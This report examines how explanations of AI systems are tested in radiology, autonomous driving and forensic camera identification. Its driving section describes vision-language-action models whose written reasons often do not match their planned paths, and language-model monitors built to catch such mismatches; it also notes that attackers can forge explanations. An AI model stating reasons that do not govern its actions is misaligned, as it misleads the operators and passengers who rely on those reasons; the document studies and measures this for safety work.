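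The maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the films as well as the lungs, which suggested a possible cause of the drop in accuracy at other hospitals. The researchers then trained another network to alter films until the classifier labelled them positive or negative, which showed what would have to change. To test their suspicion, they also edited films directly, for instance by exchanging the markers on two films, and observed how the output responded.

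DeGrave and colleagues could examine many X-rays and run experiments, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study had to decide about one patient at a time. This may be why heat maps helped to expose shortcuts in DeGrave's study but did little to protect diagnoses in Jabbour's. It also suggests that the hospital should have an analyst study the maps before release, whether or not radiologists see them.

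The analyst could take 200 films from the portable scanner and 200 from the fixed one and record how often the brightest region lies outside the lungs. Suppose this happens on 60 of the portable films (30%) and 8 of the fixed ones (4%). She would then paint out the marker and check whether the estimates change. If they don't, she should look for other differences between the scanners, such as contrast or the patient's position, and test those too.

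### Evidence from live care

Four of the 51 studies in the review took place in real or nearly real clinical care, and none of the 51 measured whether patients fared better. One of the four, a 2025 study of carotid ultrasound by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, reported better diagnoses at three centres. Ud Din and colleagues contrast it with a 2020 emergency-department study in which 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

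The emergency department's own report differs from the reviewers' account. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia in the emergency department*, by Carlile and colleagues, describes a survey of physicians about 202 X-rays. In 20% of the responses, the physician said that the AI had affected a clinical decision. These are self-reports without a comparison group, so it is unknown whether the affected decisions were better or worse, or whether the heat map mattered more than the prediction. But they don't support the claim that nothing changed, and a hospital should not cite the study as proof that heat maps are harmless in practice. The reviewers used an AI system for much of their data extraction and checked its work by hand, so it is sensible to read the original of any study that affects a purchase.

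A live study, like a reader study, needs to compare the AI's output with and without the explanation. The hospital could first measure the classifier's local error rate by running it and recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. It could then randomly assign weeks or wards to one of the two displays. Randomising single patients is riskier, because what a radiologist learns from one map carries over to the next patient.

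The outcome has to be common enough to measure. If the hospital sees 500 pneumonias a year and the classifier misses 40 of them, a month of live use will contain about 42 pneumonias and three misses, which is too few to show a convincing difference between the displays. The hospital may be able to compare the number of antibiotic courses given to patients without pneumonia, or the time from X-ray to treatment. To compare missed cases, it would need several partner hospitals or a much longer study, and meanwhile it should investigate every miss individually.

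### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The one concerning explanation requires that a healthcare professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document whose January 2026 version replaced the 2022 one.

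Even with a good heat map, the pneumonia classifier will not be exempt, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. A model that makes recommendations from laboratory values might qualify for the exemption. Its developer would have to tell users in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works, what data and studies support it, and what information is missing for the patient at hand. A chart of SHAP values gives them little of this information. A doctor who must act within minutes may also not have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

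For software that does count as a device, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published joint principles in June 2024, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles advise manufacturers to consider who needs the information, when, and how the device fits into their work. They also cover known biases, gaps in the evidence and how the device may fail. They are not binding and do not require a particular explanation method. Many clinical systems also count as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

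A manufacturer could therefore follow the transparency principles without showing a heat map. A radiologist may get more help from a sentence in the instructions reporting a higher error rate on films from the portable scanner than from a map, because she would know when to be careful. The hospital should ask for error rates by scanner, patient group and disease severity, and for a notice whenever an update changes them.

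Reporting guidelines specify what researchers should publish, but not how good a result must be. TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It covers the data, the model, its performance, fairness and the availability of code. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) observe that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a related tool for judging bias, are mainly concerned with complete methods and risk of bias, not with testing explanations. The two TRIPOD+AI items that they say require transparent explanation concern performance measures and steps to make a model fair. Researchers can satisfy the checklist without testing whether their SHAP values are faithful.

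Zhang and colleagues propose three checks to fill this gap. Researchers would confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, repeat the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resampled data sets to see whether the rankings hold, and compare the main predictors with established medical knowledge. Repeating the analysis is a sound test of stability. The other two checks need more care, because a prediction model can legitimately use a signal that does not cause the disease, and it can rely on a shortcut even when its main predictors look sensible. Researchers should therefore investigate the model if a predictor looks implausible, but they should not end an investigation just because the predictors look plausible.

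Weak evidence for the model itself is often a larger problem than the explanation. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 16 reported an explanation method, only 12 checked whether predicted risks matched actual rates, and none had a low overall risk of bias when assessed with PROBAST+AI. In 122 of the studies, the model detected or classified existing disease instead of predicting future disease. An explanation of such a model might list high creatinine, a standard sign of poor kidney function, as the main reason for the "prediction". That explanation would be faithful and plausible, but it would not help a doctor identify who will become ill next year.

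The right checklist for a study that compares displays in live care is DECIDE-AI (2022) if the study is small and early, or CONSORT-AI (2020) if it is a randomised trial, not TRIPOD+AI. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the algorithm they used, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. A hospital can write the same requirements into its contract with the vendor. It can also require the vendor to support any claim for the explanation with a comparison against the AI's output alone, including separate results for the cases in which the AI was wrong.

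## Producing and checking explanations in autonomous driving

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second, so an explanation that is quick enough for a radiologist can be too slow for a moving car. How quickly an explanation is needed depends on who uses it and when, so a vehicle programme should set the deadline before it chooses a method.

### Which uses need an explanation in real time

An onboard safety monitor has the shortest deadline. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) puts the time a vehicle has to react at roughly 100 milliseconds, or one camera frame at ten frames per second. Nobody can read a heat map that fast, so software would have to reduce the map to a number, such as the share of the heat that lies on the pedestrian, and slow the car when the number passes a limit.

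The monitor needs a signal that predicts when the detector is wrong, and that signal doesn't have to be an explanation. A heat map is worth computing only if it predicts these errors better than signals that take less computation. For example, it takes almost no computation to notice that a detection flickers from frame to frame or that camera and radar disagree.

A passenger or a remote operator can usually wait a few seconds for an explanation, because the car has often stopped by the time anyone asks. For a passenger, a message such as "waiting for the road to clear" is enough, and the car can take it from the planner's record of which object or rule caused the stop. A remote operator deciding whether the car may drive round an obstacle needs the live pictures, the detected objects and the planned path. For her, a wrong explanation is more dangerous than a late one, because it could lead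 her to send the car towards a person.

Post hoc explanation is best suited to investigating failures, where an engineer has hours or weeks. A ten-second near miss recorded at ten frames a second contains 100 frames, and D-RISE, at 70 seconds per image, can explain all of them in about two hours.

Security analysts also review alarms after the event about vehicles that may have been hacked. *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared SHAP and LIME on models that flag abnormal vehicle behaviour. LIME was faster for almost all the models and SHAP was more stable, but an attacker could make either method give a false explanation. An analyst should therefore not clear a vehicle just because its explanation looks harmless.

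### How much computation fits into one frame

At D-RISE's 14 milliseconds per evaluation, seven evaluations fit into 100 milliseconds. The detector needs one of them to find the objects, which leaves six for masks. Even seven masks would be too few for a useful map. Each mask either shows or hides a given grid cell, so there are only $2^7=128$ possible patterns across seven masks. The usual grid has 256 cells, so many cells would share a pattern and receive identical scores whatever the detector does, apart from small differences caused by the masks' shifts and soft edges.

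That timing dates from 2020 and comes from a data-centre chip, and a car's computer may be slower. *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025) reports detector timings on a Jetson Orin NX, a small board for robots and vehicles, and on a desktop graphics card. The images show underwater objects, but the timings still give a rough idea of the hardware's speed. The last column of the table shows each time multiplied by 5,000, assuming no batching.

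| Detector and hardware | Time per evaluation | Evaluations in 100 ms | 5,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, V100 data-centre chip | 14 ms | 7 | 70 seconds |
| Faster R-CNN, V100 data-centre chip | 34 ms | 2 | 170 seconds |
| YOLOv9-C, RTX 2080 Ti desktop card | 34 ms | 2 | 170 seconds |
| YOLOv9-C, Jetson Orin NX | 150 ms | 0 | 12.5 minutes |
| YOLOv9-E, Jetson Orin NX | 331 ms | 0 | 28 minutes |

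On the small board, even one detection takes longer than the frame lasts. Vehicle computers are improving. *Albireo* (2026) ran detectors on two larger boards, the AGX Orin and its successor, the AGX Thor. The Thor moves data to and from memory a third faster than the Orin and draws up to 130 watts instead of 60. But running 5,000 evaluations in 100 milliseconds would require a rate of 50,000 a second. Even if a new board were ten times as fast as the V100, D-RISE would take seven seconds, during which the car would travel 194 metres.

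A programme should measure these times on its own computer, at the image size it will use. *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) proposes modelling image preparation, detection and output processing separately, because resolution may affect each differently. Masked copies have to go through all three stages.

Gradient maps fit the deadline more easily, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that they explained detectors poorly. A gradient map explains one number, such as the probability of "pedestrian", while a detection also includes the position of a box. Another option is an amortised explainer. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) report in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* that one exists for detectors, but that it is itself a network nobody has explained.

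### A hybrid of LIME and SHAP

*A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents a faster method as suitable for onboard use. It scores every feature with LIME, then computes SHAP values only for the features that LIME ranked highest. For those features, the final score is

$$\phi^{\text{hybrid}}_i=\alpha\,\phi^{\text{LIME}}_i+(1-\alpha)\,\phi^{\text{SHAP}}_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two methods. The other features keep their LIME scores.

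On a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board than the Orin, the system took 0.28 seconds with one image network, 0.571 with a larger one and 3.889 with a network that labels every pixel. All three times exceed 100 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 7.8, 15.9 and 108 metres in them. The abstract describes the speeds as "optimal for onboard computations", but according to the conclusion, SHAP's extra computation is still a problem for real-time systems.

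The scores are also hard to interpret. The weighted average measures neither what LIME measures nor what SHAP measures, and if LIME overlooks an important feature, SHAP cannot correct the mistake. The framework then adds the scores to the rule that chooses the car's next action. This makes them part of the driving system rather than just a description of it, so an unstable score could change how the car drives. A programme that wants post hoc explanations should keep them out of the control loop.

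### Moving one heat map from frame to frame

Calderón-Peña and colleagues propose IncX, a method that uses the similarity between consecutive video frames to avoid computing a new map for each one.

1. The detector finds the objects in the first frame, and D-RISE computes a full map for each one that needs explaining.
2. In the next frame, the detector runs again. A tracking program predicts where each earlier box should have moved, then matches the predictions to the new boxes by overlap.
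3. IncX shifts and scales the old map in the same way as the box.
4. It searches for a sufficient region, a set of pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object again when everything else is hidden.

If $c_t$ is the centre of the box in frame $t$ and $\gamma$ is how much the box has grown, the new map at position $q$ is, apart from a constant factor,

$$M_{t+1}(q)=M_t\Bigl(c_t+\frac{q-c_{t+1}}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

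IncX calculates the growth of a box separately for width and height. Suppose the centre of a pedestrian's box moves horizontally from 400 pixels to 420, and the box widens from 50 pixels to 60. The width has grown by a factor of 1.2, so IncX moves a hot spot that was 10 pixels left of the old centre to 12 pixels left of the new one, at 408.

IncX searches for a sufficient region by halving the range of heat levels at each step. It first hides everything except the areas in the hottest half of the levels, then runs the detector. If the detector still finds the pedestrian, IncX tries a smaller region. Otherwise, it tries a larger one. With 64 levels, this takes six runs. In later frames, the search starts near the previous answer and needs fewer runs.

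At 14 milliseconds per run, one detection and six search steps would take 98 milliseconds, just inside the limit. The measured times are much longer. The table lists the reported times in seconds, first for D-RISE and then for IncX, on an A100, a newer data-centre chip than the V100. The data came from four driving datasets, mostly in clips of 100 frames.

| Data set | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv10-n |
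|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 170.6 → 1.1 | 130.3 → 2.5 | 44.8 → 1.2 |
| KITTI | 129.1 → 2.2 | 114.1 → 4.2 | 40.3 → 2.6 |
| nuScenes | 203.6 → 23.3 | 225.7 → 38.8 | 95.5 → 14.4 |
| VIPER | 277.4 → 22.9 | 245.3 → 27.9 | 114.3 → 9.8 |

The paper does not specify whether these times are per frame or per clip, but per frame is more likely. D-RISE used 1,000 masks here, so 170.6 seconds for a 100-frame clip would mean 1.7 milliseconds per evaluation, twenty times faster than Petsiuk and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN on the V100. If the times are per frame, even the fastest IncX result is ten times too slow for a 100-millisecond deadline, and a car at 100 km/h would travel more than a kilometre during the slowest.

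Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe IncX as two orders of magnitude faster than D-RISE. One of the twelve comparisons shows a speed-up that large, at 161-fold. The smallest speed-up is about 6-fold, and half are below 14-fold.

The shifted maps resemble D-RISE's full maps, with pixel-value correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. IncX scored within 5% of D-RISE on the insertion test, but its results on the deletion test, where lower is better, were less consistent. For RT-DETR on nuScenes, the deletion score rose from 0.03 with D-RISE to 0.12 with IncX. The sufficient regions also differed more than the maps did. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the maps had a correlation of 0.94, but the regions shared only a third of their combined area.

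A high correlation is easier to reach when both maps are coarse. In this comparison, D-RISE used masks on a four-by-four grid, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used a 16-by-16 grid for most of their examples. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, each cell of the four-by-four grid is 320 pixels wide, several times the width of a pedestrian on the far side of a junction. Two such maps can agree closely without showing which part of the pedestrian the detector used.

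### Where the assumptions of IncX fail

The formula assumes that an object only moves and changes size. A cyclist turning into the car's path or a pedestrian disappearing behind a van breaks this assumption. The underlying proof also assumes a fixed camera, but a car's camera turns with the car. Calderón-Peña and colleagues argue from their results that the assumptions are reasonable in practice, but averages over clips can hide failures in the few seconds when something turns or vanishes, which is often when near misses happen.

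Some of the heat may also lie outside the object, because detectors use context. For example, a detector may recognise a pedestrian partly by the crossing beneath her feet. As she walks on, IncX moves the heat on the crossing along with her, even though the crossing stays where it is.

A shifted map also can't show that the detector has started to rely on something else. Suppose the detector first recognises a pedestrian by her legs and then, once a parked car hides them, by her head. IncX would keep highlighting the place where the legs should be. The search for a sufficient region gives some protection because it runs the detector on the current frame. If the hottest part of the map no longer contains what the detector needs, the search has to reveal more of the picture. A programme could recompute the full map whenever the sufficient region suddenly doubles in size.

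IncX needs a full map of each new object before it can follow it. Making that map took 40 seconds in the fastest test. A car at 50 km/h travels 560 metres in that time, by which point the object is out of view. One set of masked images works for all the objects in a frame, but in town new objects keep appearing. IncX could start from a quicker gradient map instead, but that map would have the weaknesses described above.

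IncX has nothing to track when the detector misses an object, the failure an onboard monitor most needs to catch. D-RISE can explain a missed object, but only if someone draws a box around it by hand.

These limits matter less to an engineer working from a recording. For a BDD100K clip of 100 frames, computing a full D-RISE map of Faster R-CNN for every frame would take 4.7 hours, while computing one full map and 99 shifted ones would take less than five minutes. The engineer can use the shifted maps to find the frames where the sufficient region changes, then compute full maps for those frames.

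When a detector misses a pedestrian beside a parked van, an engineer can draw a box around him and run D-RISE on it. She should look at the coldest parts of the resulting heat map as well as the hottest. A cold patch means that the detector came closer to finding the pedestrian when a mask covered that area. If the patch lies on a bright reflection, glare may have caused the miss, and she can test this by editing the reflection out of the image.

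### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some newer systems use one large network, such as a vision-language-action model, for the whole driving task. The model takes in camera images and text, and produces a written reason and a planned path for the next few seconds. A typical reason is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side." A passenger could understand that without a heat map, and it seems to come from the system that is driving.

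Patapati and colleagues argue that producing the action and the reason in the same pass prevents mismatches between them. In their model, XYZ-Drive, the steering and speed come from one internal signal and the written reason starts from another, so the two could still differ. Their tests measured how often the car reached its goal, how direct its route was and how often it collided, but not whether the reasons were correct. The tests also excluded the video clips that came with human explanations. They call the system real-time but report no response time.

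Generating a written reason before the path delays the path. At an assumed 50 word fragments a second, a reason of 20 fragments would add 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, calls long written reasoning too slow for real-time driving. A developer can avoid the delay by producing the path first or in parallel, but then the finished reason can't influence the path. The survey warns that such designs may produce a statement that the car is yielding to a pedestrian together with a path that does the opposite.

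### Whether the reasons affect the path

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposed that current training doesn't create a causal link between a model's reasoning and its plan, and that models instead learn shortcuts from other text in their input. The researchers trained models with and without written reasoning, pictures and this other text. A later study points out that such comparisons show what helps in training, but not whether a trained model's plan depends on the reasoning it has just written.

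In that later study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasons of four driving models with edited ones and measured how far each model's path moved. Any change in wording might disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table gives the average shift in metres for three of the models on real driving scenes. The last row shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

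| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless marks | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Use a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate it with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and the fourth model, ORION, both responded more to missing text than to text with the wrong meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. By contrast, deleting the reason in Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from Nvidia, changed almost nothing, but a false reason moved the path by about half a metre or more.

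Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the most effective change to the text's meaning moved the path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane, so a similar error in the text could matter on the road.

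Other studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree about whether its reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave it reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found no measurable influence on the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites another evaluation, VLADriveBench, which found that the model's reasoning does shape its actions. The tests used different scenes and edits, which may explain the disagreement. Because the literature doesn't settle the question, a manufacturer has to test the version it plans to install.

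A stated reason can also be accurate without influencing the path. A model might select a path to the right of a truck, state this correctly, and then compute the path from the images alone. Editing the sentence would then not change the path. Manalu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection and 66 of 74 from another. For Alpamayo-1.5, the text and path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

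The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be low partly because the researchers compared the end of the path with the side named in the text, without allowing for bends in the road. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the same model's text described a nudge to the left to avoid a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line, but the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the text.

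AutoVLA's high figure also calls for caution, because its path depended little on the content of its stated reason. The model receives a driving instruction along with the pictures, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either causing the other.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the pictures to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. None of the new reasons mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasons depend on what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the new reason. The researchers give examples of these mismatches but do not count them.

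### Checking the words against the path while driving

Yu and colleagues tested whether a monitor could check the path against the stated reason and raise an alarm when the two don't match. They collected 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. Annotators first judged each reason without seeing the path, and counted it as reliable if it fit the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense.

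Fifty of the 150 reasons failed, 43 of them because they included a claim that the pictures didn't support. One was that the car should keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, which was actually in the next lane. Reasons for staying in the lane, a routine action, were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 10 for accelerating to overtake. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these are not failure rates for ordinary traffic. They are still too high for such text to be shown to a remote operator unless a separate check confirms it.

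Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the other 74 (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although most of the mismatched paths were safe.

The monitors used a language model to judge whether the path and the reason agreed. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, and with a much smaller model.

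| Judge and evidence | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 5.5, path and lane position | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path only | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane position | 23 | 16 |

Lane position, which requires a detailed map of the road, helped both judges distinguish following a bend from changing lanes. The monitor still made mistakes about other vehicles because its evidence included only the car's own movement. For instance, the small judge took slight acceleration to mean the car was closing the gap to the vehicle in front, without data on the size of that gap.

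As a safety alarm, the best version of the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths. A simple rule that warned whenever another road user came within the area the car could reach in two seconds flagged four. On this small sample, the written reason was a better signal than the simple rule. But the monitor also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. The model plans ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so at that rate the monitor would raise about 7,000 false alarms an hour. The real number could be far lower, because real driving is more routine than the test scenes and consecutive plans resemble one another. Developers have to measure it on ordinary drives before they let the alarm control the brakes.

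A path can also match a reason that is itself unsafe. The two unsafe paths that the monitor missed both matched what the model had written. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the best version of the monitor flagged seven. Developers also try to prevent mismatches during training by rewarding models when their words and actions agree. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), such methods encourage consistency, but guarantees still come mainly from rule-based safeguards outside the planning model.

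### Recording enough to reconstruct a failure

An investigator can explain a detection only if she can reproduce it. She needs the input images, the preprocessing steps, and the exact version of the network and its settings. The recording should also include the detector's low-confidence boxes, because a missed pedestrian may appear among them. She also needs data from the rest of the system, including the tracked objects, the planned path, the braking and steering commands, and the actions of any driver or remote operator. All of these need timestamps from one clock. If the model writes explanations, the recording should preserve the original text, because running the model again may produce different words.

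Camera images take up most of the storage. Eight colour cameras recording ten images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produce about 15 gigabytes of uncompressed data in 30 seconds. Compression reduces this but changes the pixels, and a detector that narrowly missed a pedestrian in the original images may detect him in the compressed ones. Before computing any explanation, the investigator should run the recorded images through the recorded model and confirm that the output matches the log, because otherwise D-RISE would explain an output that the vehicle's detector didn't produce.

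Investigators can learn a lot from good logs, as they did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American transport accidents, published its report in 2019. The logs showed that the system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When it finally recognised the danger, it did not brake for another second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

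Investigators also used video from inside the car and records showing that the safety driver's phone had been streaming a television programme. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Investigators did not need a heat map for any of these findings. D-RISE could have helped explain why the classification kept changing, but it could not have found the discarded positions or the braking delay, because both were in software outside the detector.

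### What standards and UN rules ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. Calderón-Peña and colleagues note that the standard emphasises tracing each weakness to the conditions that trigger it. Heat maps can suggest such conditions, but the evidence for them comes from tests, such as comparing the detector's miss rate with and without low sun.

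ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for an evidence-based argument that an AI component is safe enough for its role, covering everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a similar argument about the whole autonomous vehicle, along with an independent assessment. Both leave the choice of technique to the developer. Developers can cite explanations in the argument, but they then have to show that the explanations are reliable, for instance through tests with a deliberately planted fault.

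The UN's rules affect explanations mainly through what they require cars to record. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Regulation No. 160 requires an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds before a crash. These records help establish who was in control and how the car moved, but they need not include the camera images or the detector's output, so an investigator may be unable to run D-RISE even if the car meets both requirements.

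The UN's vehicle forum is also preparing a broader regulation on automated driving, with adoption planned for 2026, so manufacturers need to check which text applies in each market. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate approval rules. Neither the four established documents on safety and lane keeping nor the rule on crash recorders prescribes heat maps, Shapley values or written reasons. A manufacturer that wants to explain its detector's mistakes must decide for itself to keep the images and the model version, and must build storage for them into the car before a crash happens.

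## Using explanations in forensic work and in court

A forensic laboratory must expect someone to try to discredit its explanations. How much scrutiny an explanation must withstand depends on how the laboratory uses the tool's output. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, distinguishes AI that sorts material for investigators, AI that supports other evidence, and AI whose output is the main evidence. One tool can serve all three purposes in a single case. For example, it picks a video out of an archive, and an examiner studies the video and then testifies about it.

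| Stage | Most serious mistake | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | Nobody ever looks at a relevant file | A measured miss rate; explanations are optional |
| Examination | The tool recognised the scene instead of the camera | An explanation that has passed tests of faithfulness, confirmed by changing the input |
| Testimony | The tool names the wrong camera and nobody can show it | Error rates for footage like the disputed video, and everything the other side needs to repeat the analysis |

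### Sorting a seized archive

Suppose the police seize a million images, and a tool needs 5 milliseconds to score each one. Scoring them all takes 83 minutes. An explanation that runs the tool 1,000 times takes 5 seconds, so explaining every image would take 58 days. If the tool flags 200 images and the laboratory explains only those, the explanations take 17 minutes.

If a laboratory generates explanations only for the files a tool flags, it learns why the tool flagged them but not why it missed others. Suppose an archive holds 250 relevant images, and the tool flags 150 of them along with 50 irrelevant ones. The laboratory may learn from the explanations that the 50 irrelevant images all show a patterned carpet, but it can't learn why the tool missed the other 100 relevant images, one of which might show that the accused was somewhere else.

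Checking unflagged files at random rarely finds such misses. If there are 100 among 999,800 files, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the tool missed fewer than about 3,000 files.

Planting images is more informative. The laboratory copies the archive, adds 100 known images of the kind it is looking for, and counts how many of them the tool flags. If the tool flags 60, the laboratory should expect it to miss about 40% of the real images that resemble the planted ones. Explaining the 40 misses takes little more than three minutes and may reveal what they have in common. The laboratory can also explain the 1,000 files just below the threshold, which takes 83 minutes, and have someone look at them. It should keep the scores of all million files so that the defence can lower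 the threshold later or search for something else.

A looser standard for sorting is reasonable only as long as nobody treats the result as evidence. Afroze describes a federal case in Virginia, United States v. Miller (2021), in which the court treated a facial recognition match as a lead that a detective had confirmed, so it did not apply the reliability test for expert evidence to the match itself. Afroze objects that the detective made his identification after the match and was influenced by it. A laboratory can reduce that influence by giving a second examiner the flagged file among several similar ones, without telling her which one the tool picked.

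### What a camera-identification tool should rely on

No two pixels on a camera's sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, because the silicon is uneven and manufacturing is imperfect. The result is a faint, fixed pattern known as photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). *Forensic Analysis for Source Camera Identification from EXIF Metadata* calls the technique based on this pattern the best known and most reliable way to trace an image to its camera. In the usual model, the recorded image is

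$$I=I_0+I_0K+\Theta,$$

where $I_0$ is the light from the scene, $K$ is the camera's pattern and $\Theta$ is everything else, including random noise and compression. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. An examiner estimates $K$ by filtering the scene out of many images from the known camera and averaging what remains. She then measures how well that pattern matches what remains of the disputed image after the same filtering.

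A neural network trained to recognise cameras may learn this pattern or something else. If the laboratory filmed with one phone in an office and with another in a garden, the network can tell the phones apart by the background. It will also do well on test videos from the same places. Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto (2025), in *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics*, warn that such biases in experimental design can lead to misleading conclusions about black-box models.

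Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026), in *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, developed a procedure for testing whether a network follows its intended logic or depends on chance and scene content. They applied it to two leading networks that identify which camera recorded a video. For each network, they assessed the quality of the explanations, whether the most influential regions stayed in the same places, and how far the explanations depended on what the video showed. Both networks classified videos accurately, but the influential regions moved around and changed with the content. Veksler and colleagues conclude that this raises concerns about the networks' reliability in forensic use.

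A laboratory can run checks of this kind on its own tool by filming the same ten scenes with several cameras, including at least two of the same model. It then computes a heat map for each video and compares the maps in pairs. If the rank correlation averages 0.15 for videos of different scenes from one camera, and 0.70 for videos of one scene from different cameras, the maps depend far more on the scene than on the camera.

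Such a result is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the scene. The formula multiplies the pattern by the light, so bright areas carry a stronger trace than dark ones. Overexposed areas carry almost none, because the pixels have reached their maximum value. A network that relied only on the sensor could therefore still produce different maps for different scenes. Many phones also stabilise video by shifting and cropping each frame, which moves the sensor's flaws to different places in the picture. *Source Camera Identification Techniques* describes work by Liu and colleagues, who argued that scene content also affects the performance of conventional methods, particularly on small patches of an image.

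The examiner can change the input to help determine whether the network relies on the sensor pattern. She can film a blank, evenly lit wall with each camera, which removes nearly all the scene content, and check whether the network still identifies the right camera. She can also take a video from camera A, remove A's estimated pattern and add camera B's. If the network then identifies B, it responds to the sensor pattern. If it still identifies A, it may be using the scene, the phone's video software or a remnant of A's pattern, and she has to test those separately.

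Forgers can attempt the same swap. Florida International University (FIU) lists a study of networks for falsifying a video's source camera among the publications for Veksler's project. Error rates measured on genuine footage don't cover forgery, so the examiner has to state that limit in her report.

### Explanations by rules and for deepfakes

In *Source camera attribution using a rule-based explainable convolutional neural network* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Nayerifard and colleagues propose a network that explains camera attributions with rules. A rule can be more definite than a heat map. An opposing expert can test it by collecting images that meet its conditions and counting how often the network names the camera given in the rule. If the network does so for 380 of 400 images, the rule describes the network correctly 95% of the time.

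That figure measures only how well the rule predicts the network's answers. If the network names the wrong camera for 40 of the same 400 images, 10% of its attributions are wrong, however well the rule predicts them. The rule's conditions also have to refer to something a person can check, such as "if the noise in the upper left corner matches the reference pattern" rather than "if internal filter 212 is active." A rule doesn't establish whether the network depends on the scene, so the examiner would still need Veksler's checks with the blank wall and the swapped pattern.

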